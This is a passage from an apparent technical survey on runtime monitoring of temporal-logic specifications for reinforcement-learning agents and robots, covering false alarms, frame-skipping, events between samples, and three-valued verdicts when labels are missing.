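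False alarms are a more serious drawback. Suppose a decoration detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of readings, independently each time. The probability of at least one false alarm in n readings is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Episode | Per-step labelling | Boundary-only labelling with 10-step options |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 9.5% |

After a single false alarm, the monitor permanently reports "always not d" as violated. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 1,000 steps, the detector's error rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, at 0.001% per reading.

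Most alarms can be false even when the detector seems good. Suppose the agent breaks a decoration in 1% of 100-step episodes, and the detector catches every break but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps. In 10,000 episodes, there are 100 with real violations and about 940 clean ones with a false alarm, so fewer than one in ten episodes with an alarm contains a real violation. False alarms also distort learning. If each alarm carries a penalty of 1,000, as an obstacle does in the delivery gridworld of the Logical Options Framework, the same false-alarm rate adds an expected penalty of 1 to every step, which equals the gridworld's ordinary penalty per step.

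Real detectors make errors in clusters. For example, a shadow that looks like a decoration may fool the camera on every visit to the same cell. Fewer episodes therefore contain an error than if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate. Frequent reading also gives the detector several chances to catch an event that lasts several steps, which partly offsets the added risk of error. If each reading has an 80% chance of detecting a broken decoration, three independent readings have a 99.2% chance of detecting it at least once.

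### Filtering the alarms

The monitor could filter out false alarms by, for example, reporting a violation only after two positive readings in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that two consecutive readings are both false positives is one in a million, so the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 steps drops from 63% to about 0.1%.

On the five-step route, however, the agent is on the decoration for only one step. The detector correctly fires once, but the filter discards the reading, so the automaton never registers the violation. The result is the same as with boundary-only labelling, even though the agent took a reading at every step. This kind of filter is safe only if every real event lasts at least as long as the filter requires.

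A filter can also discard unreliable readings. Parać and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a proposition only if its probability, given the sensor reading, exceeds a threshold. When a positive reading gave the proposition a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well. With a threshold of 0.9, the agents could not learn the task because no reading made the proposition probable enough to accept.

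Their preferred method keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine, without using a threshold, and updates all of them at every step. If the decoration sensor fires once and the reading has a 0.8 probability of being right, 80% of the probability that the task is still alive moves to the rejecting state and stays there after the event ends.

Small doubts also add up, by the same arithmetic as before. In one of the paper's examples, a proposition still has a probability of 0.01 when its sensor has detected nothing. If that were also true of decorations, the update rule would put the probability of a violation at 63% after 100 steps without a detection. The agents in the experiments had some protection from this, because they received error-free signals of whether an episode had ended and whether they had reached the goal. A robot would need a much lower probability for undetected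 decorations, or an occasional check that resets the estimated probability of a violation.

Statistical tests can limit false alarms over a whole episode, however many readings it contains. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a barrier function, which gives each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the function is valid, this number does not rise on average as the system runs. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the barrier value and λ (unrelated to the multiplier in PPO-LTL) is a bet set before the step. If the barrier function is valid, an alarm that goes off when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of doing so in each episode.

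The drawback is again a weak response to brief events. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the agent passes close to a hazard, so that the barrier value rises by 0.8 in one step and falls by 0.8 in the next. The score is multiplied by 1.4 and then by 0.6, which leaves it at 84% of its earlier value, so the monitor registers slightly less evidence of danger after the near miss than before it. The real method adjusts λ as it goes, so the numbers would differ, but Cao and colleagues also say that isolated fluctuations have little lasting effect.

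They designed the test to check whether a safety certificate still fits the system's behaviour, not whether the agent has just broken a rule. In their trial on a learned robot policy, the monitors and a predefined intervention together reduced the number of unsafe runs and took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. An agent could run such a test alongside a plain "violated" flag, but not in place of it.

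A second detector often works better than a filter over time. When the first detector fires, the agent can run a slower, more accurate one on the same camera image. If the second wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, independently of the first, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.001% per reading, and the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 steps is about 1%. An event that lasts a single step can still be detected, because both detectors use the image from that step. Some real events will be missed, since both detectors have to catch them. If each independently catches 95%, the pair catches about 90%.

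## Events that fall between two time steps

A monitor that reads a label at every environment step is still sampling. This makes no difference in the office gridworld, where the agent jumps from one cell to the next and is never in between. A real robot moves continuously, and its designer chooses the length of a time step. If the robot takes 0.05 seconds to drive over a cable and the monitor reads a label every 0.1 seconds, the monitor can miss the crossing even though it never skips a step.

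### Frame-skipping

Many learning agents also skip steps deliberately, sensing the state only every k time steps. This is called frame-skipping, after Atari video games, where each state is an image frame. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) recount that an early system for these games sensed every fourth frame to save computation, and that later agents did better in some games by skipping up to 180 frames (three seconds at 60 frames per second).

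The agent usually repeats one action until it next senses the state. Each repeated action is then an option that always lasts k frames, and the agent senses the state at the boundaries between options. If the designer calls the labelling function once per decision, the automaton gets one label every k frames.

The paper first considers an agent that follows a fixed policy and estimates the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on. The agent receives a state, the discounted sum of the next k rewards, the state k steps later, and so on. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that the values are the same with and without skipping, because skipping only groups the rewards differently. With k = 2, for example,

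r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ = (r₀ + γr₁) + γ²(r₂ + γr₃).

They also prove that, in the long run, each state makes up the same share of the sensed states as of all visited states. Both results assume that the agent does not move in a fixed cycle. If it walked round a ring of four cells and sensed every second step, it would only ever sense two of them.

The paper is not about automata, but its argument about values extends to a reward machine that runs inside the environment and reads every label. The agent then senses the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state every k steps and receives the summed rewards, so the regrouping still works. The argument does not help if the machine reads only the labels of sensed states, because the rewards for the skipped steps then depend on labels the machine never read, and the sum is wrong before the agent receives it.

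The result about long-run shares is of limited help in checking "always not d", because the verdict can depend on a single accident. If the agent spends 1% of its time on decorations, about 1% of the sensed labels will contain a decoration, so the overall rate is right. But if k is 4 and an accident lasts one step, the agent has only a one in four chance of sensing it, assuming the timing is random.

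When the agent chooses its own actions, repeating them can also lead it into danger. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define the "price of inertia", Δ, as the most that an agent can lose, in any state and with any action, by taking the action twice instead of once before going back to the best policy. They prove that repeating every action k times costs at most

Δ (1 − γᵏ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ)).

With γ = 0.9 and k = 4, this is about 7.9Δ. They tested the idea in a gridworld with pits, where each step had a reward of −1 and each pit a larger penalty. Repeating every action three times made the pits harder to avoid, and the best achievable reward fell as k rose. Even so, the learning agents did best with some repetition, because a task with fewer decisions is easier to learn. In a football simulation, a defender that repeated each action 32 times outperformed one from a former RoboCup champion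 team, while a defender that chose a new action at every step did only slightly better than random.

Designers therefore have good reasons to skip frames. In these experiments, the agent received the penalty for a pit even if it crossed the pit between two sensing steps, so the results do not show what happens when a label goes unread.

### A distance margin for physical motion

A limit on the robot's speed can rule out some missed events. Suppose the robot never moves faster than v, reads its position every D seconds, and enters an unsafe region τ seconds after a reading. It was at most vτ from the region at that reading, and it will be at most v(D − τ) from the region at the next one. These two bounds add up to vD, so at least one is no more than vD/2. So if the robot is farther than vD/2 from the region at both readings, it cannot have entered the region between them.

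At 2 m/s, this margin is 0.1 m for readings every 0.1 seconds and 3 m for readings every 3 seconds. The 0.1 m margin is practical for a monitor that reads every step. An agent that read labels only at the ends of three-second options would need the 3 m margin, which is useless in a narrow corridor. For example, if a corridor is 2 m wide and has a strip of wet floor along one wall, no point across it is more than 2 m from the strip. The robot then fails the test wherever it drives alongside the strip, whether its route is careful or careless.

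The derivation also gives a slightly better test. The robot cannot have entered the region if its distances at the two readings add up to more than vD. With readings every 0.1 seconds, distances of 0.05 m and 0.20 m are enough to rule out an entry, although the first is below the margin. With readings every 3 seconds, the distances would have to add up to more than 6 m, and they still cannot be that large beside the wet strip.

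The monitor can do better still by using the two positions themselves. The robot can only have visited points whose distances from the two positions add up to at most vD, and these points form an ellipse. If the positions are a distance ℓ apart, the robot can have strayed sideways from the straight line between them by up to

½ √((vD)² − ℓ²).

If the robot could have driven 6 m in 3 seconds and ends up 5.9 m from where it started, it may still have strayed up to 0.55 m from the straight line between those two points. If it ends up 0.19 m away after 0.1 seconds, when it could have driven 0.2 m, it can have strayed by only about 0.03 m.

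The designer also has to add the robot's radius and the error in its position readings to the margin. If the hazard can move, v must include the hazard's speed too. For a person walking at 1.5 m/s towards a robot driving at 2 m/s, the margins become 0.175 m and 5.25 m. A speed limit does not help with a proposition that can change without anything moving, such as "the alarm is sounding".

To use the margin with an automaton, the designer can define a proposition "near" that is true whenever the robot is within vD/2 of the unsafe region. If no reading contains "near", the robot never entered the region, even between readings. This makes the "satisfied" verdict for "always not p", which is normally unreliable, reliable. But a "violated" verdict no longer proves that the robot entered the region, because it may only have come close.

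### Labels for a whole movement

The designer can label everything that happened during a time step instead of keeping the robot away from the region. The signature L(s, a, s′) allows this, provided the function uses more than s′.

In the cable example, suppose the cable cover is 0.1 m wide and the robot crosses it at 2 m/s. The robot moves 0.2 m per time step, so it can be 0.05 m short of the cover at one reading and 0.05 m past it at the next. A function of s′ alone returns an empty label both times, but a function that checks whether the line from s to s′ crosses the cover returns {cable}.

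*Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Autonomous Driving Subject to LTL Specifications* (2018) defines such a label for a car's movements. If x(t) is the car's state at time t and ℒ gives the propositions true in a state, the label of a movement e from time tₐ to time t_b is the union

L(e) = ⋃ ℒ(x(t)) for all t from tₐ to t_b.

The label contains every proposition that was true at any moment of the movement, so an automaton for "always not p" cannot miss p. But this union loses the order of events, just as one flag per proposition does over an option. It can also hide moments when a proposition was false. If a robot must stay within wifi range but leaves it briefly during a movement, the union still contains "wifi", and the automaton accepts. The designer can avoid this by adding a proposition for "out of wifi range". A union can also contain two propositions that are never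 true together, such as "in the kitchen" and "in the lab", so a rule against that combination would raise a false alarm.

A sequence of labels avoids these problems. *Physics-based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) describes a movement by the sequence of all the regions it passes through. For continuous motion, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define a trace that gets a new label each time any proposition changes. In one of their examples, a robot leaves its charger, drives through the lab and the kitchen to a meeting room, and returns to the lab, all within wifi range. The trace has five labels, however long the trip takes. An automaton that reads such a trace may have to make several transitions in one time step.

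Tumova and colleagues mention reading labels at fixed intervals as another common way to build a trace. As with boundary-only labelling, this changes the meaning of "next". Their example task uses "next" to require that the robot be in the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. A trip straight from the kitchen to the meeting room satisfies this rule if the trace gets a label only when something changes, but violates it if the monitor reads the kitchen label twice in a row.

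Labelling a whole movement depends on knowing the path. A straight line between s and s′ may approximate the path well over 0.1 seconds, but not over a three-second option that turns two corners. If the wheels can slip, two runs with the same s, a and s′ may follow different paths, and any function of those three arguments gives both runs the same label. To avoid missing events, the function must then return every hazard the robot could have met, for instance every hazard inside the ellipse. A simulator that computes several small physics steps for each action can label each step, although this is still sampling, at a shorter interval.

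### How motion planners check their edges

Motion planners can have the same problem when they build a graph of possible movements. A sampling-based planner picks random configurations of the robot, such as positions or sets of joint angles, and joins nearby ones with edges. It then searches the graph for a path that satisfies the task. Two configurations can both be safe even when the edge between them passes through an obstacle.

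Vasile and Belta (2013), in *Sampling-Based Temporal Logic Path Planning*, solve this with a planner that accepts a straight edge only if it crosses the boundary of each region at most once. Such an edge either stays within one region or crosses once into a neighbouring one, so every label along it matches the label at one of its ends. If the formula is stutter-invariant, the planner can therefore check the task using only the labels at the ends.

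In one illustration, the planner tries to join a new configuration to four existing ones. It accepts two edges that stay in free space and one that ends inside a target region. It rejects the fourth because it passes over an obstacle, although both of its ends are in free space. The same rule would reject an edge that passed through a target region but started and ended outside it, so the planner cannot overlook progress either.

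The checks took little time. In a two-dimensional test with four targets and four obstacles, the planner averaged 6.95 seconds over 20 runs, including 6.44 seconds searching for a path that satisfied the formula. Everything else, including the checks on the edges, took about half a second. In a ten-dimensional test, everything else took about 2.3 of 16.75 seconds. However, the regions in that test were boxes, which makes the crossings easy to compute. Vasile and Belta also assumed in all their tests that the robot could move freely in any direction.

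For implementing this test, the paper's text is a better guide than its printed algorithm. In the text, the planner tests the edge from the existing configuration to the new one. The first test in the algorithm instead uses the segment from the random sample to the new configuration. If the robot can reach the sample exactly, that segment has zero length and always passes, so the planner could accept an edge through an obstacle.

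In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals*, Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi (2010) use a high-level planner to propose a plan on a simplified, discrete model of the environment, and a low-level planner to search for a matching motion using the robot's physical model. Tumova and colleagues explain that such a discrete model can have one state for each region, with transitions between regions where the robot can drive directly from one to the other. A plan on this model is an ordered list of regions. As with Oh and colleagues' room-level plans, the list is complete only if the robot enters no other region on the way. If a low-level planner checked only isolated positions, the robot could cut across the corner of a forbidden region between two checked positions.

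Both designs use a known map and a path that the planner chooses. With a learned option, neither is guaranteed, but a designer who can record the option's path could apply the same edge test to each time step and request an extra reading whenever the test fails.

### How fast truth values may change

Another approach constrains the propositions instead of the robot. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds to the temporal operators, so that F[2,5] p means "p holds at some moment between 2 and 5 time units from now". Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, work out what readings at fixed intervals reveal about such formulas in continuous time.

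They require that every label last for at least one sampling period, and they call a trace with this property "non-Berkeley". Any closed interval one period long includes a reading, so every label is read at least once. Without this condition, sampling can change the truth value of even a simple formula. In one of their examples, p repeatedly switches on and off but is off at every reading, so F[2,5] p is always true in continuous time but never true on the readings.

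The condition applies to the whole label, so it is stricter than a limit on each proposition separately. Suppose the monitor reads the label every 0.1 seconds, and the robot enters the kitchen and loses wifi 0.02 seconds later. The label "in the kitchen with wifi" lasts only 0.02 seconds, so the trace breaks the condition even if the robot then stays in the kitchen without wifi for a minute.

Even when a proposition changes slowly, periodic readings show only approximately when it changes. Suppose a monitor reads p once per time unit and finds it true at times 0 and 4 but false at 1, 2 and 3. If this pattern repeats, every run of four consecutive readings includes one where p is true, so the readings satisfy F[2,5] p at every step. But p may have become false just after time 0 and true again only just before time 4. The formula's window is 3 units long and can fit inside this gap of almost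 4 units, so the formula can be false at times between steps.

Furia and Rossi correct for this by adjusting the time bounds by one sampling period at each end. When a formula holds on the readings, it is guaranteed in continuous time only with a wider window for "eventually" and a narrower one for "always". The table assumes that the monitor reads once per time unit. The first two rows give Furia and Rossi's examples, and the last two apply the rule in reverse for a designer who wants a guarantee from 2 to 5.

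| Formula that holds at every reading | Guarantee in continuous time |
|---|---|
| eventually p, from 2 to 5 | eventually p, from 1 to 6 |
| always p, from 2 to 5 | always p, from 3 to 4 |
| eventually p, from 3 to 4 | eventually p, from 2 to 5 |
| always p, from 1 to 6 | always p, from 2 to 5 |

The adjustment is small when readings are frequent. If a door must stay shut from 3 to 12 seconds after an alarm, readings every 0.1 seconds guarantee that it stays shut from 3.1 to 11.9 seconds, while readings every 3 seconds guarantee it only from 6 to 9 seconds.

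Converting continuous time to readings also requires rounding. In another of Furia and Rossi's examples, p must hold for the next 2 time units and the monitor takes a reading every 0.3 units. Two units are 6⅔ periods, which they round down to 6 for an "always" formula. For "eventually", they round outwards, so that the check on the readings is never stricter than the original formula.

Furia and Rossi's main theorem covers formulas without nested temporal operators. "Always not d" qualifies, but the coffee task does not, because it nests the later visit to the office inside the "eventually" for coffee. The usual way to remove nesting is to introduce extra propositions for the inner formulas. Furia and Rossi show that this can break the condition on slow changes, for instance when an extra proposition is true only at the instant when another one changes. They treat nested formulas without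 time bounds separately.

Even with a speed limit, a label may not last long enough to be observed, because a robot can clip the corner of a forbidden region in an arbitrarily short time. The proposition "near", which is true within vD/2 of the region, lasts longer. A robot that touches the region must be within that distance for at least D/2 seconds before contact and at least D/2 seconds after, so "near" is true for at least D seconds, which is long enough for a reading to catch it. This is the same distance margin as before, derived from the duration of an event instead of the length of a path.

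### Requirements that begin between control updates

If the designer knows exactly how the robot moves, a planner can check the whole path before the robot sets off. *Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Tron and Belta, 2019) does this for signal temporal logic. The basic statements in this logic compare real numbers, such as "the speed is at least 3", and its operators have time bounds.

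Planners for this logic often turn the formula into an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, one for each statement and time step. Yang and colleagues note that this method enforces an "always" requirement only at the time steps. In one of their tests, an object moves in a plane for one second. It has to visit one area and then another, and its two coordinates must never both be negative. The method finds a plan that satisfies the formula at every time step, but both coordinates are negative at some point between steps.

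Their remedy uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. (The barrier function in Cao and colleagues' monitor has the opposite orientation, with high values for danger.) In the simplest case, the planner requires that

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

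Checking this inequality only at the control updates could miss violations between them. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues consider linear systems and hold the control input constant between updates, so an exact formula gives the state at every moment. The planner can then calculate a lower bound on the inequality's left-hand side over the whole interval. If the bound is not negative, the path is safe throughout. With this constraint, the planner found a path for the moving object that obeyed the rule in continuous time. Solving took 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.063 seconds for the standard method.

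A second test has a requirement that starts between updates. The planner controls an object's acceleration and can change it only every 0.2 seconds. The velocity must be at least 3 from 0.63 to 0.80 seconds, and it must fall to −4 or below at some point between 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. The only update time in the first interval is 0.80 seconds. As an example that is not from the paper, suppose the velocity rises steadily from 2.0 at 0.6 seconds to 3.2 at 0.8 seconds. A planner that checks only the update times would accept this as meeting the first requirement, although the velocity stays below 3 for most of the interval, until about 0.77 seconds.

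Yang and colleagues add a time point at 0.63 seconds to the planner's timeline. The real system updates only every 0.2 seconds and cannot change its acceleration at that point, so they require the planned acceleration at 0.63 seconds to equal the one at 0.6 seconds. They also add a barrier constraint that covers the next 0.17 seconds. The planner solved this problem in 0.042 seconds, and the resulting plan satisfies the requirement without more frequent updates.

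In this test, most of the benefit comes from the extra time point. Velocity changes linearly while the acceleration is constant, so if the velocity is at least 3 at both 0.63 and 0.80 seconds, it is also at least 3 in between. The barrier constraint matters more in the test with the moving object, because position follows a curve between updates and can be unsafe partway along it even when both ends are safe.

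The method can also reject safe plans. Yang and colleagues state that a path satisfies an "always" requirement if and only if it meets their two conditions, but they prove only the "if" direction. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and drives towards it at 1 m/s for 0.2 seconds. It stops 0.3 m from the wall, but if α is 1, the left-hand side of the inequality starts at −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the planner rejects the plan. A larger α would allow it.

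The guarantee applies to the modelled path. Yang and colleagues compute the plan in advance for a linear system with known dynamics, and leave a version that responds to feedback for future work. If a wheel slips during the 0.17 seconds, the planned velocity is no longer evidence of the real one.

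## Verdicts when part of the trace was not observed

An agent cannot always read the label at every step. The detector may be too slow to run each time, or a ready-made option may report only where it ended. A monitor that ignores these gaps in effect treats each missing label as empty. On the five-step route, it reads the option as { }, { }, { }, { }, {o} and reports a clean delivery, although only the last label was observed.

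*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* traces this error to a standard assumption in temporal logic, that any proposition missing from a label is false. The label is then the same whether there was no decoration or nobody checked for one. The paper replaces each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If a label contains neither, the monitor has no information about that proposition. The paper proves that if its monitor reports "true" or "false" on the partial trace, an ordinary monitor would report the same on the full one.

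### Tracking every possible state

The same idea works for whole missing labels if the monitor keeps a set of automaton states instead of a single state. Let S be the set of states the automaton could be in before a gap, and let W be the set of label sequences the gap could contain. After the gap, the set becomes

S′ = { δ*(q, w) : q ∈ S, w ∈ W }.

When the monitor reads a label, W contains only that label. At the end of the episode, the verdict is "satisfied" if every state in the set of possible states is a success, "violated" if every state is a failure, and "unknown" if the set contains both.

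Suppose the agent already has the coffee, so the set of possible automaton states is {u₁}, and it reads a label only at the fifth step of the office option. During the first step, it could deliver the coffee, break a decoration or do neither, so the set grows to {u₁, delivered, broken}. The next three unread steps don't change the set. At the fifth step, the label {o} moves u₁ to "delivered", while the other two states stay the same because they are final. This leaves {delivered, broken}, so the verdict is "unknown".

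| What the monitor uses for steps 1 to 4 | States after step 4 | States after reading {o} | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption that the labels were empty | u₁ | delivered | satisfied, without evidence |
| No information | u₁, delivered, broken | delivered, broken | unknown |
| A proof that the route avoids decorations | u₁, delivered | delivered | satisfied |
| A proof that the route crosses a decoration first | broken | broken | violated |

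The "?" of an ordinary monitor represents uncertainty about the future, so it disappears when the episode ends, whereas the "unknown" in the table is about the past.

Later labels can sometimes resolve a gap. In the mail example, a later office label resolves the gap whether or not the agent picked up mail during it. For "always not d", a gap produces the set {clean, violated}, and no later label can remove "violated". A later reading of d would remove "clean". After the gap, the verdict can therefore only be "unknown" or "violated", unless other evidence rules out a decoration in the gap.

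A monitor can also put a gap in place of an observed label that may be wrong. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) combines the traces of several observers by keeping the events they all agree on and putting a gap wherever they disagree. If one camera detects a decoration and another does not, the agent can keep both possibilities open.

### Event streams with losses

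State sets come from research on monitoring software, where checking every event can slow a program down. Kushwaha and colleagues model a loss by listing, for each symbol the monitor can receive, the event sequences it might replace. In their example, a program goes through a collection, and the symbol 2 can replace any two fetches or updates. The stream c2un breaks the rule whatever the two missing events were, because a fetch (n) directly follows an update (u). The stream cn2nn2 comes from a run that broke the rule, but a run that obeyed it could have produced the same stream.

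Their monitor reports a violation only if every possible original stream is a violation, so it raises no false alarms. They prove that no other monitor without false alarms can detect a violation that this one misses. On the five-step route, it would not report a violation, because one of the possible states is a success.

They also describe the opposite design, which raises an alarm if any possible state is a violation and therefore never misses a violation. Running both designs gives the three verdicts: "violated" if both raise an alarm, "unknown" if only the second does, and "satisfied" if neither does at the end of a completed task.

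A programmer who wants all three verdicts has to leave out one of the paper's simplifications. To save memory, the first design treats sets that differ only in "violated", such as {clean} and {clean, violated}, as one state, since it raises no alarm for either. For an agent, {clean} means that nothing has gone wrong and {clean, violated} means that something may have. Keeping them apart takes little memory in the office, where the monitor can store the set in four bits, one for each state of the coffee automaton. For very large automata, the monitor can replace a set with a larger one that contains it. This makes "unknown" more common but cannot make a definite verdict wrong.

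Kushwaha and colleagues tested the first design on 26 rules from a public database of software properties. They generated random event sequences of 3 to 25 events and switched the monitor off at random. With light losses, it processed 85% of events on average and detected roughly 60% to 95% of the violations, depending on the rule. With heavy losses, it processed 54% of events and detected roughly 15% to 70%. It raised no false alarms, as the proof guarantees.

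These rates may not carry over to a trained agent. A random sequence can break the same rule several times, which gives the monitor several chances to detect a violation, and the researchers found that detection tended to improve with longer sequences. An agent that has learned to avoid decorations may break only one, in the middle of an option.

The paper's treatment of program loops is closer to the case of options. The monitor reads nothing inside a loop and receives a single symbol when the loop ends. For each automaton state in which the loop could start, an analysis of the program code tabulates in advance which states are possible when it ends. An option could use the same kind of table, with its boundary in place of the end of the loop. Producing the table would be difficult, because a learned policy in a physical environment has no program text that describes everything it might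 encounter.

### Gaps in measured quantities

Some requirements involve amounts as well as events. In *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) monitor streams of values with exact times. They assume that the start and end of each gap are known, that anything could have happened inside it, and that every imprecise value has a known range.

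The method replaces each operation in the specification with a version that accepts gaps and ranges. The output provably covers the result of every possible way of filling the gap, so a definite result is always correct. In the main example, the monitor adds up values since the last reset. After a gap, the sum is uncertain until the next reset makes it exact again.

Battery use works the same way. Suppose a robot may use at most 20 units between charges and has used 10 when an option begins. The monitor misses four steps, each of which uses between 1 and 3 units, so the total is now between 14 and 22 and the verdict is "unknown". With a limit of 25, the verdict would be "satisfied so far". Charging resets the total but does not show whether the robot had already exceeded 20 units.

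Leucker and colleagues prove that each of their operations is as precise as possible on its own, but combining operations can still lose information. For example, one operation replaces each event's value with its time, and another looks up the latest value. After a gap, the two together can leave the time of the latest event completely unknown, although it cannot be earlier than the last event before the gap. Leucker and colleagues fixed this case with a single operation that does both jobs.

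The method's output was less precise than the best possible output for four of the eight specifications tested, and equally precise for the other four, which included simple counts and sums. The comparison used short traces with a few momentary gaps, because the number of ways to fill the gaps grows exponentially.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that stores its information about the system as logical formulas. The designer can add assumptions about how the system behaves. The formulas can keep growing, but for true-or-false values and linear arithmetic the researchers simplify them so that the monitor needs only constant memory and still gives the same results. They tested it on car emissions and heart-rate monitoring.

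### Filling gaps with probabilities

A state set does not record how likely each possibility is, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes methods that estimate these probabilities. They first learn a hidden Markov model from complete traces. In such a model, the system moves at random between states that the monitor cannot observe, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different events.

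While the monitor is on, the algorithm uses observed events to advance the automaton and correct the estimate of the hidden state. When the monitor is off, the algorithm updates the probability of each automaton state using the model's probabilities for the missing events. It also takes as input a probability distribution for the length of each gap. It then computes the probability that the trace has violated the requirement.

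Suppose each unread step of an option has a 1% chance of containing a decoration, independently of the others. The chance of a violation in four unread steps is then 3.9%. If the monitor knew only that the gap was equally likely to contain 2 or 10 steps, the chance would be the average of 2.0% and 9.6%, or 5.8%. This averaging is unnecessary if the agent counts its steps, because the length of the gap is then known.

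Probabilities are unnecessary if the state set already gives a definite answer. Bartocci and Grosu introduce their problem with the rule that c must eventually follow every a, and the trace a, b, b, c, gap, b, c. If the trace ends there, it satisfies the rule, because the final c follows any a that occurred in the gap, although Bartocci and Grosu write that nobody can be sure it does. If the trace had ended in b, the state set would have contained both possibilities and an estimate would have been useful.

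The first algorithm's extra computation often took more than ten times as long as monitoring the events would have, so it doesn't help if the aim is to save time. A second version looks up precomputed results in a table, which uses more memory. A third follows a limited number of randomly sampled histories, so the designer can trade accuracy for speed.

They also use "peek events", which are low-overhead observations of part of the system's state at the end of a gap. In the office, the agent could check whether its cup is full. After a coffee run whose labels were not read, a full cup would rule out u₀, but it would not show whether the agent had broken a decoration.

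The model must be learned from complete traces, so someone must have read every label earlier. The model describes how the system behaved then. If the option's policy has changed since, or someone has moved the decorations, the estimate may be wrong, and the error may not show in the labels at the boundaries.

### When a definite verdict is possible

The strongest results on this question come from systems in which several robots report to one verifier. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary that can block or delay any message but cannot forge one. They consider incidents that a finite set of events from at least two robots can prove and no further event can disprove, such as several robots together exceeding a shared limit.

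If an adversary can block messages, no monitor can always be correct, always give a definite verdict and always answer by a deadline. The proof compares two runs. In the first, every event of the incident happens, but the adversary blocks the message about one of them. In the second, that event never happens. The monitor receives the same messages in both runs, so it must give the same answer, and either definite answer is wrong in one of them. A correct monitor with a deadline therefore needs a third verdict.

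The argument applies to options even without an adversary, because a route that avoids decorations and a route that crosses one can produce the same trace of labels at the option's boundaries.

Kekatos and colleagues also show when a definite verdict is possible. If the events that arrive prove an incident, the monitor can report a violation even if others are missing. It can rule out an incident only if it can establish that it has received every relevant event. Each of their robots numbers its events, so a jump from 7 to 9 shows that event 8 is missing. Losing the last event leaves no gap in the numbering, so each robot also sends a regular summary with its highest event number. If a summary doesn't arrive, the verifier can detect that the robot has gone silent.

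The researchers tested a swarm of four robots, blocking some messages and varying what the robots sent. In the table, a false all-clear is a confident report of "no violation" when a violation had occurred.

| What each robot sent | Bytes per reporting period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| All events, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
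| The summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

Leaving out the summary reduced the data by less than 7% and caused 25 false all-clears. The 26 "unknown" verdicts in the first row don't indicate a typical rate, because two of the three test runs contained a deliberate fault. The verdicts treated as correct came from running the same monitoring code on the complete data, so the tests check how the system handles missing evidence, not whether the rules are right.

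An agent can adopt the numbering with little overhead by attaching the step number to every label and sending the total number of steps at each boundary. If an overloaded monitor drops a few labels, it can then identify which ones are missing. Like the robots' verifier, it can also state how far its verdict applies, for example by reporting that the trace had no violations up to step 40 and is unknown after that.

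But numbering does not solve the problem of boundary-only labelling, because it only shows that steps 1 to 4 are missing, which was already known. To return "satisfied", the monitor needs some other basis for concluding that nothing forbidden happened in those steps.

### What a gap inside an option can contain

These methods apply to options only if the monitor can locate each gap in the trace. It usually can, because the agent knows when an option started and can count its steps. In Kauffman and colleagues' model of an unreliable channel, by contrast, a lost label leaves no gap in the trace.

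The methods also need a limit on what can happen inside the gap. Without one, a single unread step makes "always not d" unknown. The limit may come from a map, the robot's physics or an analysis of the option's policy, but it must cover every possible run. Never seeing d in training is evidence that d is unlikely, but it does not remove "broken" from the set.

A map and a step count can sometimes rule out a missed event, as in the following example, which is not from any of these papers. Suppose an option takes k steps from cell x to cell y. The agent could have been in cell z after t steps only if z is at most t steps from x and at most k − t steps from y. If no cell with a decoration meets both conditions for any t, the agent cannot have broken a decoration.

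Now suppose the office is five cells away in a straight line, with a decoration on the third cell. If the option took five steps, the agent must have crossed the decoration, so the verdict is "violated" even though no label was read there. If it took seven steps, the agent could have gone around the decoration, or it could have gone straight and bumped into a wall twice, so the verdict is "unknown".

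*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) uses similar reasoning in continuous time. The designer expresses assumptions about the system's possible behaviour as timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. The paper's experiments illustrate how these assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts and let a monitor check requirements about events it cannot observe.

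A wrong assumption brings back the original error. If the map leaves out a decoration, the monitor removes "broken" from the set and reports "satisfied" with no more justification than a monitor that fills gaps with empty labels. However, the designer has written the assumption down, so someone can check it.

### Whether "unknown" is useful

A monitor that often returns "unknown" may seem of little use. The robots that sent only summaries never received a false all-clear, but they never received a useful verdict either. For "always not d", one unexplained gap at the start of an episode rules out "satisfied" for every later step.

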